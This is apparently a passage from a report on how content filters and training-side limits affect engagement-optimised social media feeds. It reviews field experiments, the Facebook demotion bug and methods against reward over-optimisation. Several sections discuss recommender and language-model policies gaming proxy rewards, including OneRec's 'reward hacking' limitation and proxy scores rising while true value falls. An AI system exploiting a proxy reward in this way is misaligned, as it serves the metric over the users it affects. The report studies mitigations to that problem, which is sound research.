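In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down the X feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and classed the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added hostile posts instead. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

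Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five rules. One moved up posts that scored highly for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second also moved down insults and moral outrage, making it the closest of the five to a demotion filter. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenge stereotypes of the parties. The fifth added news from 95 sources.

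The other two experiments, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) and *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), tested hard filters. Both filters hid posts and comments that a classifier predicted roughly a third or more of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

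| Study | Platforms | Users analysed | Length of treatment | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days | Hostile political posts moved down, or extra ones added |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 9,386 | 3 to 4 months before the last survey | Five rules that reorder, replace or add posts |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2025 | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | 742 | 6 weeks | Toxic text hidden |
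| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026 | Facebook, X, Reddit | 664 | 6 weeks | Toxic text hidden |

### Fewer harmful posts on the screen

In the first sense of "limit", a filter caps how harmful any single post can be. The hard filters came close to doing this, by their own measure. In the 2026 experiment, toxic posts and comments made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw. Piccardi and colleagues' demotion cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91%, but participants could still reach those posts by scrolling far enough.

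These figures come from the same kind of classifier that did the filtering, so they can't show what the filter missed. The classifiers process only text, and the one used in the 2025 experiment tends to be oversensitive to swear words. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. The experiments therefore show that a filter placed after the recommender can enforce its rule almost completely, but they don't show that the rule covers everything harmful.

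There is also evidence that engagement ranking shows users more of the posts such filters would block. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 Twitter users' ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 SD. The study did not test a filter, but one for angry or hostile posts would probably block more of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, as the worked example predicts when the forbidden items attract engagement.

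### Engagement fell on some platforms and rose on another

If filters cap proxy reward, engagement should fall when researchers add one, as it did in the 2025 experiment. Hiding toxic text lowered an index of time spent, reactions, posts, advertising views and similar measures by 0.054 standard deviations. Users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9.2% drop, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Toxic posts therefore seem to attract more engagement than the posts that replace them.

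However, participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22% more) on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. This result makes it more plausible that users who turn down a recommendation find something else to consume, as Chee and colleagues assume in their model. A filter can therefore reduce one platform's proxy reward by more than it reduces users' total exposure to harmful content.

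Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment could have missed a large one. Users shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15% instead of 4.96%. The relative falls of 38% and 16% were too uncertain to distinguish from chance in a week-long trial. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, so moving them down the feed may not have reduced engagement much.

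In the largest experiment, active time averaged over Stray and colleagues' five rules fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X (p < 0.01). Four of the five rules appeared to increase time on X. This may be because X ranks posts by predicted likes, replies and other actions rather than minutes spent, so a content rule can lower the ranking score and still keep people on the site longer. Some of the rules also added posts, which a pure filter can't do. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed doesn't always reduce engagement. This also means that a content rule may not cap every measure of engagement.

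### Whether users were better off

Researchers have no single agreed measure of true value, and their results differ depending on what they asked. The table shows the main survey results. The intervals for Stray and colleagues are outer bounds calculated from their significance levels, and the last interval is calculated from the reported standard error.

| Study | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
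|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | Same | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Stray and colleagues, all five rules | Affective polarisation (favouring one's own party over the other) | −0.027 SD | Within −0.054 to 0 |
| Stray and colleagues, all five rules | Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD | Within −0.067 to −0.009 |
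| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026 | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | +0.15 SD | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The first two rows are good evidence that hostile posts affect readers, because removing and adding them moved feelings in opposite directions. But the effects were similar in size, even though removing posts cut exposure by 91% and adding them raised it by only 23%. The intervals are too wide to show how the effect depends on the number of posts. In short surveys inside the feed, users shown fewer hostile posts reported 5.05 points less anger on a 100-point scale (2.42 to 7.68), and also less sadness. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on either.

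Stray and colleagues' rules reduced polarisation a little and raised trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. Moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down had no significant effect, but the difference between these two re-ranking rules could be due to chance. Users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the rules that added news or challenged stereotypes. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey. The dropout rate didn't differ between the groups, which makes bias less likely.

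The 2026 hard-filter experiment is harder to reconcile with the case for filtering. Hiding toxic text worsened users' mental health, raising the share with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by 12.1 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random for one control group had no effect, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the harm. The researchers attribute it mainly to loneliness. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, and the effect was larger for users who saw more posts from peers.

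The symptoms remained elevated twelve weeks after the start, and the results were similar during and after the 2024 US election campaign. The finding still needs replication. Only 664 of the 1,394 people enrolled met the conditions for the analysis, and the questions on loneliness were added too late for the first wave's six-week survey. Stray and colleagues' larger trial found no effect on well-being, though it used a different scale and mostly did not hide toxic posts.

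If this finding holds, it challenges the worked example's assumption that every blocked item lowers true value. A content rule is itself a stand-in for what is good for users. The 2025 survey experiment also gives reason to doubt the assumption. It found only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They did not want more money to read a post with swearing than a similar clean one, and they rated the post with swearing more entertaining. The toxicity filter would remove both hateful posts and posts with swearing.

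These experiments measure whether a filter raises or lowers true value at one level of optimisation. They don't test the strictest sense of "limit", in which more optimisation never lowers true value. That would require comparing weaker and stronger optimisation with the filter in place, and all of them left the strength of the platform's ranking unchanged.

Milli and colleagues come closer to measuring over-optimisation, because they compared a chronological feed, which involves little optimisation for engagement, with a ranked feed, which involves a lot. Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking increases time spent. Users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD, p = 0.022), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (−0.18 SD, p = 0.005). So there are signs of over-optimisation for political tweets but not for the feed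 as a whole. The study had only two levels of optimisation and no filter, so it can't locate the point where more optimisation starts to make the feed worse for users, or show whether a filter would move that point.

When the researchers re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect measure of true value, at least for anyone who cares about what people learn about their political opponents.

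### The Facebook fault as an unplanned test

Facebook's ranking fault provided the opposite test by disabling demotions across a whole platform. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates the bug to 2019, about two years before engineers noticed its effects. Business Insider reports that they fixed it on 11 March 2022 and that the affected posts included nudity, violence, claims that fact-checkers had reviewed and content from Russian state media.

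The rise in views that The Verge reported is relevant to the first sense of "limit", but it probably overstates what demotion had achieved, because the fault promoted the posts. There were also no randomly assigned groups to compare, so other changes in those months could have contributed to the rise. It is also somewhat uncertain which rule failed. Slashdot's *A Facebook Bug Mistakenly Elevated Misinformation, Russian State Media for Months* quotes a version of the article that refers to posts from repeat misinformation offenders, so part of the failed rule may have been based on the account and not the content.

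The immediate loss of demotion is more likely than retraining to have caused most of the increase. Facebook had time in those six months to retrain its policy on clicks that the promoted posts attracted, but Protocol describes the surges as intermittent, and a change in what the policy had learned would more likely build up than come and go. View counts don't measure whether users regretted what they saw.

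### Why short tests miss adaptation

The 2025 experiment hid toxic posts from 391 people. Twitter had about 600 million users, so even if all 391 changed their behaviour completely, the data used to train the shared policy would hardly change. Creators wouldn't notice the loss of a few hundred readers either. Experiments like this measure a filter's immediate effect on its users while the policy and the stock of posts stay almost constant.

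The policy could still have responded to individual users, since it draws on each person's recent clicks. Both hard-filter experiments checked for this by measuring the posts the platforms sent before the extension hid any. In the 2025 experiment, the average toxicity of these posts was identical in the two groups. In the 2026 experiment, the toxic share was 7.8% for the control group and 8.6% for the treated group, a difference that could easily be chance. So the rejection rate did not detectably change in six weeks, and a user whose filter was switched off would have gone back to much the same feed.

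Only Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted long enough for users to settle into new habits. Industry experience suggests that this takes about three months, and the experiment's last survey came three to four months after the rules took effect. But the experiment was far too small to change what creators make or what the platforms' shared models learn.

The 2025 experiment found one sign that filtering changes what people post. Participants' own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. If a platform filtered everyone's feed, this effect would further reduce the supply of toxic posts. But the participants were responding to the tone of what they read, while professional creators would be responding to lost reach and might look for whatever the rule still allows.

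Stray and colleagues expect their rules to work better across a whole platform than in their trial, because creators would be rewarded for constructive posts and less polarised users would share less polarising material. That is plausible for rules that reward something good. If a filter only blocks content, however, adaptation could also weaken its effect, because both the policy and creators can shift towards harmful content that the filter misses. The short experiments therefore don't show whether the long-run effect is larger or smaller than the immediate one.

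Platforms have run larger tests, but these leave the same gap. Facebook's demotion of borderline nudity lasted only three weeks, and Kalra's experiment in India replaced the ranking instead of adding a filter. Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election, which Stray and colleagues summarise, limited reshares, demoted like-minded sources or restored chronological order. They found no effect on polarisation, but none of these changes depended on what a post said. YouTube's 2019 reductions and the Facebook fault affected whole platforms for months without a control group.

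### An experiment that would separate the effects

A platform could test the question directly by varying whether users see filtered feeds independently of whether the policy trains on filtered logs. It would start with two copies of the same policy, each serving half of its users with the filter and half without it. The first copy would retrain only on logs from its users without the filter, and the second only on logs from its users with it.

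Let V(filter, logs) be the average true value in each group. The filter's total effect then splits into two parts:

V(on, filtered) − V(off, unfiltered) = [V(on, unfiltered) − V(off, unfiltered)] + [V(on, filtered) − V(on, unfiltered)]

The first bracketed term is the filter's immediate effect. The browser experiments give only a rough estimate of it because the platform's own filters stay on. The second term is the effect of training the recommender with the filter in place.

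The worked example shows why all four groups matter. At β = 1, with blocked items replaced by allowed ones during training, the average true values are:

| | Policy trained on unfiltered logs | Policy trained on filtered logs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | −4.10 | 0.26 |
| Filter on | 0.27 | 0.27 |

If the platform tested only the policy trained on filtered logs, switching the filter off would lower true value by just 0.01, and the filter would look useless. The policy has learned to prefer the allowed items, so it rarely picks the violent video. Once it retrained on unfiltered logs, it would discover how many clicks that video attracts, and true value would head towards −4.10. A short removal test can therefore badly understate what a hard filter does. (Demotion is less prone to this error, because demoted posts still appear in the logs.)

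To test whether the filter stops true value from falling, the platform would also need to run each combination at several optimisation strengths, for instance by varying how far each policy may move from a common starting point. Three strengths would require twelve groups. If true value with the filter on still fell between the middle and highest strengths, the filter would fail the most demanding test, even if it raised true value at every strength.

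The measures of true value must not be used in the reward or the filter. Suitable measures include surveys about regret, clinical scales like those used in the 2026 experiment, and records of what participants do on other sites. Independent raters should also check a sample of the posts shown, because the filter's classifier can't count the posts it misses. The platform should repeat these measurements after each of several retraining cycles. YouTube's policy received new data every several hours, so retraining doesn't have to take long, but users may need three months to adjust and creators may need longer.

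Such a trial would need more survey responses than researchers could collect through browser extensions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Stray and colleagues' 0.027 SD between two groups, they would need about 21,500 responses in each, or roughly 260,000 across twelve groups. Surveying participants before the trial would reduce this number by accounting for existing differences between them.

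Creators' responses are also hard to measure, because creators post to users in every group at once. If a filter halves a post's reach among 1% of the audience, the creator loses only 0.5% of the total and has little reason to change. An experiment would need to assign whole markets, such as separate language communities, to different groups. There are few such markets and they differ in many ways, so the estimates would be much less precise. The platform would also have to choose a rule it could responsibly switch off for months, such as a demotion of rude but permitted posts, so the effect of its most important prohibitions would remain untested.

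## Limits placed on the reward or on training instead

The experiments on live feeds did not change each platform's ranking goal. A platform can also change that goal or limit how far it optimises the ranking for it.

In the worked example with 24 items, suppose the platform surveys users and adds their answers to the reward with a weight w. If the answers measure true value exactly, the new reward is

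(u + b + c) + w × (u − b − c) = (1 + w)·u + (1 − w)·(b + c)

Above w = 0.4, item A has the highest reward of all 24, so full optimisation achieves the best possible true value, 5. The violence filter only removes C, which leaves B first and A third, because a filter keeps the remaining items in the order the proxy gives them. Changing the reward can reverse that order. Using both measures lowers the weight needed to put A first from 0.4 to one third, because the filter removes C.

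Surveys are less reliable than this in practice. If users notice only half the harm of a misleading title, the weight has to exceed one half. Few users answer surveys, so the platform has to use a model to predict everyone else's answers, and training can then exploit that model's errors. What users say they want can also differ from what is good for them, as Milli and colleagues' re-ranking of tweets suggested.

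A platform can also reweight the signals it already has, as Facebook did when it stopped counting angry reactions.

### Staying close to the starting policy

A KL penalty keeps the reward as it is and makes it costly for the policy to move. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues give for language models, engineers maximise

average proxy reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

As in the worked example, the solution weights each item's starting probability by exp(β × proxy reward), so of two items that start out equally likely, the one with the higher proxy reward ends up more likely. The penalty therefore weakens the effect of the proxy's ranking but, like a filter, doesn't correct that ranking.

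The best size of penalty depends on the filter. In the worked example with C filtered out, true value is close to its peak, at 0.80, when the divergence is 1.1 nats, and is 0.27 at 2.2 nats. Without the filter, a divergence of 0.4 nats lowers true value from 0.04 to −0.62, so the best penalty would allow no divergence.

A KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. It also keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy, so it protects users only to the extent that the starting policy serves them well. In a feed, the starting policy usually imitates an earlier recommender that engineers had already optimised for engagement.

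Engineers can also make the reward model's scores more cautious. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores conservatively, for example by using the lowest. With reinforcement learning, this always reduced over-optimisation in their tests, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy that searches for high scores, so that the model gives that policy's answers low scores while still fitting the human preference data.

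Both methods target answers that the reward model overrates. In a feed, they would help with videos whose watch time the model overestimates. But a misleading title does attract clicks, so every model trained on clicks would rate it highly, and even the lowest of their scores would be high.

### Stopping before true value falls

Engineers can also stop training early, if they can tell when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

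Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise. When the policy reaches a face, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward. If this new direction is more than 90° from that of the true reward, the true reward falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance.

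The stopping rule uses this slowdown. Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, so it can't lower the true reward while φ + θ is below 90°. This is the same as requiring that

proxy gained per unit of distance ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

Training should stop as soon as the next step would break this condition. For θ = 30°, this happens when the proxy rises at less than half its initial rate.

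The rule works well in the worked example once the filter has removed C. For a single recommendation, the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is their correlation across items, which is 0.48, so the angle is 61°. The table follows the steepest path from an even choice among the 23 allowed items:

| Point on the path | Share of A | Share of D | Share of B | Proxy reward | True value | Proxy gained per unit of distance afterwards |
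|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.26 | 9.79 |
| First face | 28% | 33% | 39% | 6.11 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| A disappears | 0% | 33% | 67% | 6.67 | 0 | 0.71 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7 | −1 | – |

The threshold is sin 61° × 9.79 = 8.56, so training stops at the first face, where true value is highest. (This peak is higher than the 0.80 in the earlier tables because the steepest path drops all twenty dull items first.) Without the filter, the correlation is −0.17 and the angle is about 100°, so even the first step lowers true value and no stopping rule can help. Karwowski and colleagues don't consider filters, so this application is an inference, but it suggests that a filter can make early stopping useful by removing the items on which the two rewards disagree most.

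Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with 30,400 combinations of settings. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. The rule prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The other 80.7% had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward.

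The rule also requires an estimated upper limit on the angle. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. In the worked example, a platform that set the limit at 5° would continue past the first face, and true value would drop to zero.

### Setting a target for each reward

Most feeds combine several rewards, and each may stop being a good guide at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look for these levels, which they call proxy points, and train the policy to reach them without going further. Their most successful version minimises the divergence from the starting policy, subject to

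average reward i = target i, for every reward i

During training, an algorithm increases the weight of any reward below its target. When a reward is above its target, its weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how much the model's wording overlapped with the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a stand-in for true value. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best targets for them together differed from the best target for each alone.

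With exact targets, the model finished with higher true value than under standard training with a KL penalty. It also degraded less when training lasted three times as long. But raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse.

With a single reward, this method adds little to a KL penalty, because the policy that reaches a given average reward with the least divergence also solves the penalised problem for some value of β. In the worked example with the filter, a target of 4.84 gives the same feed as β = 0.5. Constraints are more useful with several rewards, because a platform could then stop pushing for watch time while still trying to increase replies.

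Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the targets requires some access to the true objective. Their first approach used ten preliminary training runs. A later variant searches for the targets in one run, but still has to measure performance on the true objective repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward model and chooses the most conservative target from several runs, which suggests that the turning point is hard to locate even in a laboratory.

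Another weakness is that the mathematical guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for constraints that set minimums instead of exact targets. These minimums resemble those that a content rule might set for well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. However, proving that training meets a target does not show that the target is right.

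### Penalising changes in taste and repetition

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, build preference drift into the objective by scoring each chosen item three times:

engagement under current tastes + ν₁ × engagement under initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement under "natural" tastes

Natural tastes are those the user would have developed with random recommendations. If a policy changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones, the first term rises but the other two may fall.

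They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. At each step, the user picks an item and then adopts tastes that the feed seems likely to satisfy. The users start near 130°. Near 80° and 270° they choose more predictably, which makes them easier to keep engaged, so a policy that plans ahead has a reason to move them there. The table shows total scores when the policy trained directly on these users, with all three terms weighted equally:

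| Engagement measured under | Short-sighted policy, no penalty | Long-term policy, no penalty | Long-term policy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead increased engagement by moving users to tastes their original selves would not have shared. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%. The increase in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised policy was trained to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

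A real platform can't observe users' tastes, so they also trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories and used it both to train the policy and to evaluate it. The user model's estimate for the unpenalised policy was 7.17, but the actual sum was 3.36. For the penalised policy, the estimate was 15.15 and the actual sum was 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two policies correctly, but they were less accurate for the unpenalised policy, which needed checking more.

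In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that such a penalty also gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests. They suggest training on the feedback that a hypothetical, uninfluenced user would give. The policy then gains nothing from changing users' tastes or keeping them fixed. But it can still change them by accident, and the method doesn't prevent filter bubbles.

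Accounting for boredom in the reward is one way to address filter bubbles. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that recommenders wrongly assume satisfaction stays the same however often a user sees similar items. They first train a model on past data to separate a user's interest in an item from the effect of overexposure. They then train the policy on the satisfaction this model predicts for recommendations the user may never have received.

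In an invented example, satisfaction equals interest / (1 + 0.2n), where n is the number of similar items the user has recently seen. A user's interest is 0.9 in boxing and 0.6 in recipes. After two boxing clips, a third would still give more satisfaction than a recipe (0.64 against 0.60), but after three, a fourth would give less (0.56 against 0.60). A diversity re-ranker could produce the same switch, but here the penalty for repetition comes from data about users, and the policy can plan for it.

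Gao, Wang and colleagues report higher total satisfaction than with other methods. Their test used ratings from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in which 99.6% of the possible pairs of users and videos have a rating, so they could score almost any recommendation without guessing. But they also programmed the simulated users to get bored and leave, which favours a method that accounts for boredom. A policy can also earn a high reward by varying its misleading titles.

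### One model in place of the cascade

Kuaishou has since replaced much of its cascade with a single model, which changes where content rules can act. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model handled about a quarter of requests in the company's two main apps and raised time spent by 0.54% in one and 1.24% in the other. It represents each video as three codes and generates recommendations one code at a time, much as a language model generates text word by word.

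The OneRec team first trains the model to imitate which videos users saw and watched under the old system, then uses reinforcement learning. For a sample of users, the model proposes 512 videos, and a reward model scores each one. Training makes the model more likely to propose videos that score above the group's average and less likely to propose the others. The team leaves out the KL penalty because imitation training continues at the same time and keeps the model stable.

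A neural network trained on clicks, likes, watch time and other behaviour computes the reward, called the P-Score, for each user. The team prefers this to a weighted sum because weights are hard to set by hand and are the same for everyone. But the P-Score still measures engagement, and it has no list of weights like the one X published, which lets anyone see how much a reply counts compared with a like.

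The team adds other goals, such as the health of the video community or exposure for new videos, as extra rewards. It complains that in a cascade, fixing one stage causes problems in another, so engineers keep adding patches. But those patches had also been limiting viral content. Without filtering after the model, the share of viral content rose, and the team responded by lowering the reward for such videos.

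OneRec uses training to encourage something a filter could enforce, that each output corresponds to a real video. It represents videos as combinations of codes. Each code has 8,192 possible values, which gives about 550 billion combinations, and most don't correspond to any video. Reinforcement learning made these invalid outputs much more common. The team's preferred explanation is that lowering the probability of low-scoring videos concentrates probability on the model's top choice and leaves many valid combinations no more likely than invalid ones. To counter this, OneRec adds a separate reward of 1 for valid outputs, and the algorithm discards invalid ones without penalising them.

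A content rule could work the same way, giving a reward of 1 for permitted videos. The model would then learn to avoid whatever the classifier catches, according to the earlier calculation for a fallback of zero. This is an inference, since the team uses the reward only for validity.

OneRec's tests also show how hard it is to detect over-optimisation from within such a system. When the model generated 512 candidates instead of 8, the P-Score rose from 0.08 to 0.34, and every predicted type of engagement rose too. Picking the best of 512 random draws corresponds to a divergence of 5.2 nats, compared with 1.2 for the best of 8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that proxy scores can keep rising after true value starts to fall, and the OneRec team measured no equivalent of true value in this test.

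The team's next report, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), lists "potential reward hacking due to proxy reward signals" as a limitation of relying only on reward models. The new version adds feedback from real users, and time spent in the two apps rose by a further 0.467% and 0.741%. However, this feedback still records engagement rather than true value.

A more recent method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the reward while the model generates recommendations. In tests on Kuaishou's live-streaming data, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that this moved the candidates towards business goals, as reinforcement learning does, and that different rewards produced clearly different results. Staff could therefore change the goal without retraining, which had been an advantage of filters. The system can also apply a hard filter during generation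 by blocking the codes of forbidden videos.

### What a filter still does better

A filter can remove an item completely, whereas a penalty in the reward only makes it rarer. If engineers subtract 5 from C's reward in the worked example, C still makes up 8% of what users see at β = 0.5 and 3% at β = 1. Even a small share may be unacceptable if the content is illegal or dangerous.

Rules are also quick to change, and their effects are easy to trace. A new prohibition applies from the next request, and staff can list every post it removed. If engineers change the reward, they have to retrain the policy and then find out what else has changed, because the new reward affects the ranking of every item. However, a filter that is a trained classifier can be as hard to interpret as the P-Score.

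The filter's errors are also largely independent of the reward model's. If a reward model hugely overestimates how long people will watch a shocking clip, that mistake doesn't make the filter more likely to let the clip through. KL penalties, early stopping and reward targets all use the reward model's faulty score and only limit how far the policy optimises it.

This independence weakens if engineers put the classifier's output into the reward, because training then favours posts that the classifier wrongly accepts. A platform that does this needs a second classifier, trained on separate data and kept out of the reward, to find what the first one misses.
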